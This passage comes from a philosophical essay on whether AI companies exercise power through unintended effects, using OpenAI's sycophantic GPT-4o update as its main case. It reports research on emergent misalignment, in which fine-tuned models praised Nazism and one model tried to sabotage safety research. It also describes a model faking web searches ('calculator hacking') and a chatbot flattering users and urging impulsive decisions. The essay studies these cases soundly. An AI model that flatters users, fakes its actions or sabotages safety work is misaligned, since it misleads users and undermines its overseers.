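Lukes states the condition more plainly in the chapters from 2005. He says on page 68 that power does not require intention, actual foresight or positive action, and on page 76 that unintended effects must be foreseeable to count. He mentions pollsters who influence an election without meaning to, and powerful people who receive deference they never sought. On page 12 he also withdraws his earlier definition, by which A exercised power over B when A affected B contrary to B's interests. He now accepts that people can be powerful by serving the interests of others. Good effects can therefore count, so OpenAI may have exercised power over Brandon Estrella when its model talked him out of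 suicide, if it could have known that such conversations would happen.

In a preface written in 2025 and published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes still holds that power may exist without anyone deliberately exercising it, and that it belongs to human agents rather than machines. He declines to say how recent developments in AI should change the way we think about power, if at all, because, he says, nobody can yet be confident about their impact.

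### A model that misbehaves

Two of Lukes's remarks about unintended effects support different conclusions about an agent's power. On page 79, he suggests that someone who gets his way on an issue has more power if he also produces significant unintended consequences. But on page 76, he says that consequences that frustrate an agent's intentions may show a lack of power to control events. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to teach children algebra, but the chatbot just gives them the answers. Does this make the company look more powerful or less?

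The company has less control over the chatbot than it wanted, but that does not reduce its influence on the children. A farmer who cannot keep his bull in its field has less power over the bull than a neighbour with a better fence, but the bull can still hurt people on the footpath. The company lacked the power *to* make its chatbot teach, but it still had power *over* what the children learned. Lukes seems to have something similar in mind, because he goes on to say that we can hold people responsible when they have the power to help or harm others and fail to realise it.

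Lukes's remark on page 79 needs a limit, though. If every unwelcome effect added to a company's power, the company would grow more powerful with each fault in its products. Lukes can avoid this result because he adds "other things being equal" and is thinking of somebody who gets what he wants and also has further effects. The algebra chatbot doesn't fit that description, because it gave away the answers instead of teaching.

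Both remarks are about how much power an agent has, not whether a particular effect was an exercise of it. The controller's satisfaction or dismay is a poor guide to that question. OpenAI was pleased with the update after the trial and embarrassed by it within days of the release. But a user who asked about his business plan on the Friday was in the same position as one who asked on the Saturday, regardless of how people at OpenAI felt by then.

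A controller's lack of control is sometimes a valid excuse. Suppose a developer alters the model behind a dentist's booking assistant overnight without telling her, and in the morning the assistant starts congratulating patients on putting off their treatment. The dentist could not have discovered this in advance and had no chance to refuse the change, so by the foreseeability test she has not exercised power over those patients. The developer could have tested the new version, so it may well have exercised power over them.

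### Is the account circular?

On page 67 Lukes says that landlords and officials who could do something about a housing shortage are "powerful because responsible". We would normally reason the other way round, holding a lifeguard responsible for a drowning because she could have swum out. If we need to know who is responsible before we can say who has power, and who has power before we can say who is responsible, then a judge who knows neither cannot work out either.

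Morriss avoids this problem by weakening the connection between power and responsibility. According to Lukes, Morriss regards it as "essentially negative", meaning that people can escape responsibility by showing that they lacked power. Lukes thinks this understates the connection. He says that to decide who is powerful, we have to choose which of many influences to concentrate on, and we choose those for which we can hold somebody responsible.

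A judge can apply the test without settling who is responsible. She asks whether the agent's conduct changed what people did or was enough to change it, whether the agent could have acted differently, and whether it could have found out about this effect. Responsibility explains why we draw the line there, just as maturity explains why we set a minimum voting age. A clerk at a polling station can apply the age limit by checking dates of birth, without assessing anyone's maturity.

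Power can also be defined without mentioning responsibility. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* defines an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. This definition fits the lifeguard well but is harder to apply to effects that the agent doesn't know about. Suppose a woman finds an unmarked switch in her new flat and turns it off, and her neighbour's heating stops. She could choose whether to touch the switch, but it is unclear whether she could *voluntarily* determine whether her neighbour was cold. Under the foreseeability test, that depends on whether she could have found out what the switch did.

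We cannot safely infer an exercise of power from responsibility. Lukes points out in his dialogue with Hayward that the law may hold someone responsible for a bankruptcy she had no part in causing, because of her position. He and Hayward also agree that people can have a political responsibility to put right what they are not to blame for. A new chief executive who inherits a flattering chatbot has to deal with it, but when she starts the job she has not yet exercised power over anyone through its flattery. OpenAI accepted responsibility when it wrote in May that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", but this does not show that it had exercised power.

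### Does power then depend on moral judgement?

Lazar asks whether someone is exercising power so that he can then ask whether they are entitled to. If we had to decide whether they are to blame in order to answer the first question, we would already have answered part of the second.

Hayward makes a related complaint in her dialogue with Lukes. She does not want students of power to spend their time wagging "a moralizing finger", and she argues that if we recognise power only where we can find someone responsible, we may overlook limits on people's freedom that society created and could remove. For example, over the last century many middle-class white families left the older American cities for the suburbs. They took their taxes with them, and poorer black residents found it harder to get decent housing, but most people would not blame a family for moving.

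Lukes replies by separating several kinds of responsibility. He and Hayward both distinguish moral responsibility, which concerns praise and blame, from political responsibility, which concerns who must answer for a situation and do something about it. Lukes adds legal responsibility and historical responsibility, as when historians trace the rise of Nazism to the treaty makers at Versailles. These distinctions weaken the objection, because a regulator can find, without morally blaming anyone at a company, that the company exercised power and must answer for it.

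It does not remove the objection altogether. Lukes calls his own view of power "ineradicably evaluative". To compare the power of two agents, we have to decide which effects matter more. He thinks, for example, that a judge who can sentence people to death has more power than one who cannot. We also have to decide how hard someone should have looked for an effect. A company could discover almost any effect if it spent enough money and waited long enough, and we expect more tests from a drug company than from a bakery because a bad drug does more damage than a bad loaf.

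Other parts of the question are factual. Whether flattery is wrong has no bearing on whether a test for it existed in April 2025, or on what that test would have revealed about GPT-4o. Joshua Knobe's chairman case suggests that people call a side effect intentional because it is bad, and they may say "they should have known" for the same reason. A judge can check herself for this bias by imagining that the update had made users more patient with their children, and that OpenAI had the same hints of this before the release as it had of the flattery. If she would say that the company could have known about the flattery but not about the patience, she is judging the harm rather than what the company could have known.

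### Careless accidents

The foreseeability test also covers cases that few people would call exercises of power. The landlord who raised his rents could have predicted that the bakery would lose its customers. Lukes would probably accept that the landlord exercised power over the baker, because he says that decisions to raise prices can close off choices for people the decision-maker has never met. This is reasonable for a landlord who owns a whole street. A yawn that sets off another yawn is also foreseeable, but we can exclude it as trivial, as Lukes excludes his own power to move air by speaking.

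A driver who looks at his phone and knocks down a cyclist is a harder case for the foreseeability test. The harm was serious and foreseeable, and he could have acted differently, so by that test he exercised power over the cyclist. That sounds wrong, because he wasn't running any part of her life when he hit her.

A defender could say that drivers do have power over cyclists and that this one used it carelessly. Another possible reply is that the drug company decides what thousands of patients will take, while the driver decides nothing on the cyclist's behalf. The second reply seems closer to the truth, but it is about what each could do to other people and how they did it, not what they could have known. Foreseeability may be necessary for an unintended effect to count as an exercise of power, but the driver's case suggests that it is not enough.

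### GPT-4o by the foreseeability test

OpenAI could have blocked the April launch. After the withdrawal, it promised to block future launches based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics looked good, and doing this earlier would have required no new technology.

The update also changed what users read. If the late March version was already sycophantic, as the New York Times reporters concluded, the update caused only the extra flattery. A user whom the March version would have praised just as warmly was no worse off because of the update.

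OpenAI says in its May post that it expected the update to be fairly subtle and so did not announce it in advance. This is evidence of what people there foresaw, but it does not show what they could have foreseen if they had tested for flattery.

If tests that were possible before 24 April 2025 would have revealed the increase in sycophancy, OpenAI exercised power over its users by flattering them, even though it did not want to. It did not exercise that power on the day of the release if only several days of use by millions of people could have revealed the increase. Reports that staff were worried about sycophancy, and that a competitor had a test for it in 2022, make the first possibility more likely. But nobody has published what such a test would have shown about this version of the model.

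A company may be able to discover that its chatbot praises people too much, but not that it will urge some of them to act on impulse. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. That makes the worst conversations harder to foresee than the flattery, though no outsider was in a better position than OpenAI to notice what people were asking. A judge could reasonably find that the company exercised power when its chatbot flattered a user, and still be unsure whether it did so when the same chatbot encouraged him to quit his job.

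## Establishing what the controllers could have found out

To decide whether OpenAI could have foreseen the flattery of April 2025, a judge has to work out what someone in its position could have learned before the release. She already knows the outcome, which makes this harder, so it helps to consider the evidence in a fixed order.

1. Fix the date. This is the last moment at which the controller could have held the system back, usually the day of release. A hospital that buys triage software in March and accepts an update in June has two dates, and the answer may differ between them.
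2. Collect what people had published by that date about systems of this type.
3. Collect what the controller knew privately from test results, staff messages and complaints about earlier versions.
4. List the tests that somebody could have run by then, and what each would have cost in money, computing and delay.
5. Work out what those tests would have shown.

We can expect a large AI developer to follow published research week by week. A dentist with an automated booking assistant will hear of a problem only from her supplier or a newspaper, so the same research paper may count against the developer but not against her. Private knowledge counts only against the organisation that has it, but it counts even if it never reached senior managers. If a junior tester has noticed a fault, the managers could have found out by asking him.

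The cost of a test has to be reasonable given the harm it might prevent and the size of the company. OpenAI was already paying for a trial with real users, so adding questions about flattery would have cost little more.

The last step, asking whether the test would have revealed the effect, is easy to skip. A company may have neglected a cheap test that it had good reason to run but that the model would have passed. The neglect was a fault, but it doesn't make the effect foreseeable.

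### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Sometimes one publication changes what every developer ought to check. In February 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues released a finding that had surprised them. The fuller version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), appeared in *Nature*. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for help and the answer contains an undisclosed security hole.

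The researchers expected the model to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80 per cent of the time. They also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In about 20 per cent of its answers, the model recommended enslaving humans, gave harmful or illegal advice, praised Nazi ideology or produced something similar. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions. The researchers used GPT-4o to score each answer for harm and threw out the incoherent ones. They called the effect "emergent misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour at odds with what a model's developers want. The rate rose to about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

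Betley and colleagues then varied the training examples. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had explicitly asked for, say for a computer security class. For the journal version, they also trained models on number sequences written by another model that had been instructed to be evil. These sequences were full of numbers like 666 and 911, and training on them also produced misalignment, most strongly when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

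Before publishing, the group asked other researchers what they thought would happen. Owain Evans, one of the authors, told 80,000 Hours that respondents to this "little survey" did not expect the result, and that he knows of no earlier theory or argument that predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up paper, also describes the finding as highly unexpected to the experts. The survey was small and Evans's own group ran it, but records of what specialists thought before they heard a result are rare.

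A company that fine-tuned a chatbot on sloppy code in January 2025 therefore could not have foreseen that it would start giving customers malicious advice. Asking the chatbot eight questions would have exposed the problem at almost no cost, but nobody had a reason to ask them. The company was in the same position as the early cigarette makers. A company that did the same a year later had a reason to ask, and it also had the group's data, which anyone can download.

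Publication can also reassure people, sometimes wrongly. Evans describes models that Anthropic trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that its staff could measure how dangerous a model without safeguards would be. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended. The company may not have been able to predict this from the insecure-code experiments, because Betley and colleagues had also tested models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests and found that these did *not* become broadly misaligned. Someone who had read the paper closely might have worried less about Anthropic's models than someone who had seen only the headline. But Evans also reports that Anthropic researchers let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks in a setting close to the company's normal training, and that it became broadly misaligned and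 even tried to sabotage safety research. A developer who has read that result has a reason to check any model that could have cheated during training.

### Predicting the effect without waiting for it

Several groups have since tried to predict emergent misalignment before the training that causes it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fed prompts to a model before fine-tuning and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They did the same with the harmful training examples, then measured how far each prompt's activations were from the examples' average. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more evil answers to the prompts that had been closer. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always got more evil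 answers.

That is a strong result, with two qualifications. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time before correlating them, so their measure would probably be less accurate for a single prompt. They also used training data that they knew to be harmful. A developer can use their measure to predict where the damage will be worst, but it is less help in judging whether an innocent-looking set of examples will do damage at all. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

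*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested AI systems on predicting a model's failures from its training data. It collected more than 5,000 forecasting problems about 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure. A program that screens training data removed problematic examples more accurately when it had the AI systems' forecasts.

Other results make prediction look less reliable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open-source models showed emergent misalignment consistently, and stopping the training early usually prevented it. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would be enough. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) showed that details as small as the length of the training answers could change the outcome. A developer in 2026 therefore has every reason to test for emergent misalignment after fine-tuning a model, and can't safely rely on prediction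 instead. This is a light burden, since the test questions take little effort to run.

### The kind of failure or the particular one?

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update about two months after researchers had shown that extra training could worsen GPT-4o's behavior in unexpected ways. Did that finding make the update's flattery foreseeable?

If we describe both events as "unwanted behaviour after further training", the earlier one made the later one foreseeable. But every developer knows that further training can have unwanted results, so nearly everything is foreseeable on this description. A very specific description has the opposite problem. Nobody could have known that the model would praise a certain man's plan to open a restaurant on a certain Friday, and if controllers had to foresee effects in that much detail, almost no unintended effect would count as foreseeable.

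When a nursery leaves its gate open beside a busy road, the staff can foresee that a child may wander out and get hurt, but not which child, or that an ice-cream van will hit her. Most people would think this is enough foresight, because it already gives the staff a reason to shut the gate.

The kind of failure should count, then, as long as we describe it narrowly enough for the controller to know what to test or change. "The model may misbehave" is too vague for an engineer to act on, but if she knows that the model may flatter people, she can show it a hundred bad business plans and read what it says about them. By this standard, OpenAI had warning of flattery from its own staff's discussions of sycophancy, but not from the insecure-code experiments.

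Urging someone to act on impulse is a different failure from flattery, since an engineer would need different conversations to test for it. But the two are close enough that a company can easily foresee one from the other. If it knows that its model praises whatever people propose, and that some people propose to leave their jobs, it can predict that the model may urge some of them to quit on impulse.

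*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight behaviours separately, and some models with similar overall rates of misalignment behaved quite differently. A low overall rate could even conceal a large change in one behaviour. A company that watches only the overall rate may truthfully say that it saw nothing wrong, but it could have found out more by checking each behaviour separately.

The accuser can still choose a vague description that suits its case, and the company a very detailed one that suits its own. The best safeguard is to take the description from documents written before the event, such as test plans, complaints and company rules. OpenAI's rules, for example, already discouraged sycophancy by name, so the category did not have to be invented afterwards.

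### One conversation in a hundred thousand

Some failures are so rare that ordinary testing will probably miss them. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to stop taking prescribed medicine once in every 100,000 conversations. If every conversation carries the same risk, the chance that the company sees no case in 10,000 test conversations is (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If the chatbot then has 10 million conversations a day with the public, it will give this advice about 100 times a day.

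| Test conversations | Chance of missing the behaviour entirely |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | less than 0.01% |

A company needs about 3/*p* conversations, here 300,000, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Whether that is a reasonable demand depends on the system and the harm. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which tests customer-service agents on simulated customers, ran batches of 100 conversations in under ten minutes. At ten minutes per batch, running 300,000 conversations one batch at a time would take about three weeks.

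A company that has a reason to look for a particular problem can need far less testing to find it. Suppose only one conversation in 1,000 concerns medicines, and the chatbot gives the bad advice in one out of 100 of those. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but 300 test conversations about medicines, which take half an hour, have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour. A company that tested at random for a whole week at the same speed would still have more than a one-in-three chance of missing it.

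Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, showed how to estimate risks that a test is too small to reveal. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so even a prompt that gets a good answer on the first try has some probability of producing the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They measured this for every prompt in a test, sometimes by asking repeatedly but mostly by calculating it from the model's probabilities for each word.

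The failure rates of the riskiest prompts follow a pattern that researchers can extrapolate beyond the test. If *p* is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then −log *p* is roughly *Cn*⁻ᵏ, so each tenfold increase in *n* shrinks −log *p* by the same proportion. Researchers estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. For example, if the model fails 0.1 per cent of the time on the riskiest prompt in 100 and 1 per cent of the time on the riskiest in 1,000, −log *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Taking off another third gives 3.1 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, a failure rate of about 5 per cent, and doing so again gives 2.0 for the riskiest in 100,000, or about 13 per cent.

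Jones and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, tried this on the company's Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, deployment sizes and models, the figure was 72 per cent. They underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. That margin of error is wide, but a company can still use such forecasts to judge whether to expect roughly one dangerous answer a month or one an hour.

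The method has limits that matter to a judge. It assumes that the public will ask the sort of things the testers asked, and Jones and colleagues checked it only on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Because someone has to name a behaviour before measuring it, the method can show how often a known kind of failure will happen but won't reveal a kind nobody has thought of.

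Later work by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples this measurement needs. They alter a model's activations to create an unsafe copy that gives bad answers more often, then give each bad answer less weight according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This gives the same estimates as repeatedly asking the original model, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that asking only once can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. The open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 dangerous requests when asked once, but to 74 per cent of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

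Only someone with access to a model's internals can make the unsafe copy. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that works without that access, although its estimates vary a good deal with the model and with the prompts people are likely to send.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI researchers have also tried to discover failures that nobody had listed in advance. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take past ChatGPT conversations without the users' names, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. Other models then grade the answers for known faults and search them for new ones. After release, the researchers compare their predictions with what happened.

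The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For faults whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only the faults that involve forbidden content. For those faults, the replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the prompts. The researchers' estimates of how often each fault would occur were no better overall than assuming no change, though they were better for the faults that changed most. Their biggest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model does a sum with its web browser and acts as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute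 most of this error to differences between the test set-up and the live service.

Replays will still usually miss very rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million will miss it about 90 per cent of the time, as in the smaller example. Sheahan (2026) accepts in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some "unknown unknowns" will appear only when the public starts using a model.

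A judge shouldn't hold OpenAI to this method in the GPT-4o case, because its researchers described it only later. She also doesn't need it, because the flattery was common enough for users to notice within days. If it had appeared in just one answer in 20, a test of 100 answers would have had a less than 1 per cent chance of missing it.

### What a developer and a deployer can each find out

OpenAI could replay ChatGPT conversations because it is both developer and deployer. An outside researcher or a small firm that builds on a company's model doesn't have those conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how much this matters by using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates of how often OpenAI's models misbehave were off by a factor of about three on average,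 which is surprisingly good for such old data. But for six faults related to agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

Developers can also see inside a model, choose its training data and withhold it from everyone. A deployer can usually do none of these things, but it knows about the people it serves. A supermarket chain that uses a program to rank job applicants knows, or can easily find out, how many of them are returning to work after caring for a parent, while the firm that built the program may never have seen an application.

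A deployer can also test a system in its own setting. *Screen Before You Serve* describes tests that found technical faults and worsening behaviour before any customer met them. But the tests used imitations of the tools that change real records, so they couldn't show what the agent would do to an actual account. A deployer that tests this way can't discover some effects before full launch unless it first releases the system to a few customers and watches closely.

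The two controllers therefore need to be judged separately. In the hiring case, the developer could have tested the system on invented applications that differed only in a gap of several years, and the chain could have compared the rankings with its own files. If the developer had run its test and kept the result to itself, the chain might still have found the problem in those files. A shop with three applicants a year would have had too few files to find it.

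### The same question in European law

A similar question arises in product liability law, because some products turn out to be dangerous in ways that nobody could have discovered. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software. Article 11(1)(e) exempts a company from liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

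"Objective" means that a company can't plead that its own staff didn't know about the defect. On this wording, it also can't plead that it had no reason to look, so the rule is stricter than the foreseeability test. A court might well decide that a defect of this kind was discoverable in January 2025, because anyone could have tested a fine-tuned model by asking it eight questions, even though the experts in Evans's survey didn't expect the result.

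The period that counts also includes the time the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that runs its own chatbot therefore can't rely only on what people knew at release.

For software, Article 11(2) removes the defence that the defect did not exist when the product first went on the market. So if a company breaks a sound chatbot with a faulty update, it can't escape liability by proving that the original version was safe. It may still argue that nobody could have discovered the fault. However, member states may keep existing laws that deny companies this argument, or introduce new ones for specific types of product.

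The European Union corrected the start date in May 2026, and the directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The GPT-4o update came out before then. Most of its effects, such as a man coming to think too highly of his poetry, would have fallen outside the directive anyway, because the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to property or data.

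The directive determines only who pays. A regulator deciding who exercised power could still sensibly adopt its rule that the company must prove its own excuse, since the company has the test results and the old versions of the model.

### Judging with the ending in view

People who know that something happened tend to think it was always likely. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed in a 1995 experiment how strongly this affects judgements of negligence. Some participants decided whether a city should take a precaution against flooding, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others considered parallel evidence in an imaginary trial after a flood had damaged someone's property, and 57 per cent found the city negligent for not taking the same precaution. Instructions given to a third group to counteract the effect made no significant difference.

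The blog post *on emergent misalignment* describes people on Twitter who said, once the result was out, that they had expected it. Evans answered one of them by pointing to a survey he had given researchers before they heard the result. Some of the people on Twitter may really have expected it, but without a prediction made beforehand, neither they nor anyone else can tell.

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to prevent it, so a judge should find another way to reduce it. She can give the documents from before the release to a specialist who doesn't know what happened and ask which tests he would have run. She may struggle to find such a person for a famous case like GPT-4o, but most cases get less attention.

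Companies can help by writing down their predictions. Williams and colleagues finalized their forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in use before looking at how often it had, although they had changed their method slightly after the model came out. If developers filed such forecasts before each release, a judge could read what they had expected.

She can also have an old version retested with questions written before the problem was discovered. Williams and colleagues did something similar with GPT-5.1 and concluded that their automated search would have found calculator hacking before the release. They already knew there was something to find, and they treat this one success as limited evidence.

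### Ignorance by choice

Sometimes a company doesn't know about an effect because it preferred not to find out. For example, a safety team might propose a test for flattery, and a manager might refuse because a bad result would delay the launch and stay in the files. Under the foreseeability test, he is no different from a manager who never thought of testing for flattery, because both could have found out. His motive makes him more blameworthy, but it doesn't make the effect more foreseeable. If the model would have passed the flattery test, he still behaved badly, but he could not have foreseen the effect.

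A controller who refuses to run a test also prevents a judge from getting the evidence she needs. The European Union's directive solves only part of this problem. It requires a court to presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, unless the company can prove otherwise, but a company that never ran a test has no result to disclose. The directive's burden of proof helps more, because a company that wants to use the defence that a defect was undiscoverable has to prove it, and showing that it never looked isn't enough. In a case outside the directive, a judge can ask the company to run the missing test on a stored copy of the model. If the company deleted the copy after complaints had begun, she can reasonably assume that the result would have been bad.

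Some gaps in a company's knowledge are innocent. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations from business customers and from users who had not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. This made the test less complete, but a company that promises not to read people's conversations should keep its word. Privacy is still a poor reason not to test at all, since testers can use public conversations or write their own.

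A judge should be more suspicious if a company stops measuring something after the first bad result, or tells its staff to discuss a fault only by telephone. Nothing like this has come out about OpenAI and the April update. The company was reportedly already working on tests for sycophancy, which suggests that it was slow rather than afraid of the answer. The supermarket chain would deserve more suspicion if it had asked its software supplier never to compare applicants with and without career breaks, to avoid having to act on the result.

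## Was an ability used?

Foreseeability did not settle the case of the driver who looked at his phone and knocked down a cyclist, so a judge who finds an effect foreseeable must still ask what the controllers were able to do and whether they were using that ability when the effect came about. Both questions come from Peter Morriss, who treats power as a disposition in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987).

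A disposition is a property that shows itself only under certain conditions. Sugar is soluble even when dry, and a woman who speaks Portuguese still has that ability when she is asleep.

Not every disposition is an ability, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "ability" for agents' powers, and adds that agents also have powers that are not abilities. The philosopher Pablo Gilabert gives an example in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*. If someone falls into a pond by accident, his body displaces water, but he doesn't have this power as an agent. A company whose chatbot flatters people by accident might be like the man who falls in, or more like someone who splashes another person while swimming.

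### The exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy

Morriss warns against two mistakes that he takes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. One is the exercise fallacy, which is to treat a power as the same thing as its use. David Hume saw no real distinction between the two, and critics have accused Robert Dahl's followers of recognising power only when they could watch somebody exercise it. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, gives the example of a musician. People can observe her ability to play only when she plays, but the ability and the playing are different things. A regulator would commit the exercise fallacy if she decided that OpenAI had no power over its users in a month when it made no changes to ChatGPT.

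The vehicle fallacy equates a power with its vehicle, meaning whatever provides that power. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is a substance, not the power itself. Lukes agrees that this is a mistake and cites Vietnam and Iraq, where the United States could not get its way despite its enormous military means. An AI company's computers and its hundreds of millions of users are vehicles. If nobody at the company knows how to make the chatbot more honest, having more users doesn't give the company that ability.

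Dowding objects that reducing power to resources is no fallacy if we measure resources relative to what other people have. A bidder with a thousand pounds is powerful at an auction where nobody else has more than fifty. For a chatbot company, we would then have to consider how easily its users could switch to another service, as well as how many it has. This correction seems fair. Resources measured this way can be good evidence of how much power a company has, but they can't show that it was using that power on a particular Friday.

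### Ability and ableness

Morriss also distinguishes ability from what he calls "ableness". An ability holds across a range of ordinary conditions, while ableness depends on the conditions a person is actually in. A pianist on a train has the ability to play a sonata but lacks the ableness, because the train has no piano.

Suppose a head teacher has hired a tutoring chatbot on a contract that runs until July. She knows how to replace a tutoring program and did so last year. In May the chatbot starts telling pupils that their essays are brilliant, and the supplier won't change it or release the school early. She has the ability to replace the chatbot but not the ableness, so she isn't exercising power over the pupils by keeping it through May and June. She may have exercised power over them when she signed the contract, since she could have refused it then.

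Ableness is a better guide than ability for judging a single effect, because people can use their powers only in the circumstances they are in. Ability matters more to a regulator who wants to compare two companies or work out what one of them might do next year.

A single success doesn't prove an ability. Kenny observes that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime without being able to do it again. The researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code were in a similar position when they first produced, by accident, a model that recommended enslaving humans. Once they had worked out which training examples produced the effect, they had the ability to produce it on purpose, and so did anyone who downloaded their data.

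Parietti objects that definitions of this sort are circular, because they explain power as the ability to do something but can explain an ability only as a power. He thinks Morriss has brought the question back to the right level without solving this problem. But Parietti also allows that we can say what any *particular* capacity is, and a judge needs only that. She can determine whether OpenAI could have made ChatGPT blunter by the following Monday without a general definition of power.

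### What Morriss requires by way of intention

Having a power does not require any intention. A man with a box of matches is able to burn down his neighbour's shed even if the thought horrifies him.

Intention is harder to leave out when we consider what people bring about. Morriss distinguishes *affecting* something, or changing it in some way, from *effecting* it, or bringing it about. We can affect a person but not effect one, though we can effect a state of affairs that does not yet exist. He holds that power concerns what people can effect. His example is a man who takes out his wallet and is robbed by a thief who sees it. The man affected what the thief did, but we would not say that he exercised power.

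Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, uses this example to argue that the robbed man did not exercise power. Abizadeh reads "effect" as "accomplish", so that people effect only those outcomes that they in some way favour, and the man did not favour the robbery. If he had been a police officer showing his wallet to catch a known mugger, he would have favoured it in some way, and so would have exercised power.

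Morriss doesn't need to go so far, since his main subject is what it is to *have* power, and someone can be able to bring about a result she will never favour. His distinction implies that causing a result is not enough to count as exercising power, so he disagrees with anyone who counts every consequence of a product as an exercise of its maker's power. Anyone judging a particular case still has to work out what using an ability involves.

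### A safe and its combination

People are sometimes physically able to make every movement needed for a result but still unable to bring it about. In *Ability and Possibility*, Schwarz imagines that Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. Her fingers can turn the dial to any number, so nothing about her body or the safe prevents her from opening it. Yet it seems false that she *can* open it. Schwarz uses the example as a problem for the simple theory that people can do whatever is possible given the relevant facts. If the combination consists of three numbers from 0 to 99, Maisy has a one in a million chance of opening the safe with a single guess.

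In *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), the philosopher Alvin Goldman connects power with getting what one wants. Roughly, a person has power over an outcome if it would happen if she wanted it to, and would not happen if she wanted to stop it. Knowledge matters on this approach because wanting something produces results only through what the person believes she should do. If Maisy wants the safe open, she will guess at the combination, and the safe will stay shut.

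In a weaker sense, someone who doesn't know a safe's combination is able to open it, because she can make the right movements. Philosophers sometimes call this non-epistemic ability, meaning ability that takes no account of knowledge. This sense is no use to a company that makes safes, since a lock is worth buying only if people who don't know the combination can't open it. It isn't much use for judging an AI company either. Some set of values for a model's billions of internal numbers would probably make it an excellent marriage counsellor, and the company could enter them if it knew them, but we wouldn't conclude that the company had decided to withhold good counselling.

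Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, examine the theory that people have the ability to do something if they are disposed to do it when they try. The theory gives the right answer about Maisy, but they find that it inherits some problems from older theories. One familiar difficulty is that people may be unable to try. A man who is terrified of spiders would succeed in picking one up if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try. A developer that has never thought of an effect has a similar problem, because it can't try to produce the effect or prevent it.

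Now suppose that the combination is on a card in Maisy's desk drawer. She can't open the safe immediately, but she can once she reads the card. A developer that could find out in a week how its training produces flattery is in much the same position. The foreseeability test therefore bears on ability, because what the controllers could find out affects what they could soon learn to do or avoid. When nobody could have discovered an effect, the controllers can neither deliberately cause it nor deliberately avoid it. If Maisy has no way to learn that 17, 42 and 8 open the safe, she can't take care to avoid those numbers when she plays with the dial.

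OpenAI was better placed than Maisy, because it knew how to reward answers that users liked and it wrote ChatGPT's system prompt. It clearly could have made a flattering chatbot on purpose in April 2025. The remaining question is whether it was using that ability when it made one by accident.

### Measuring control

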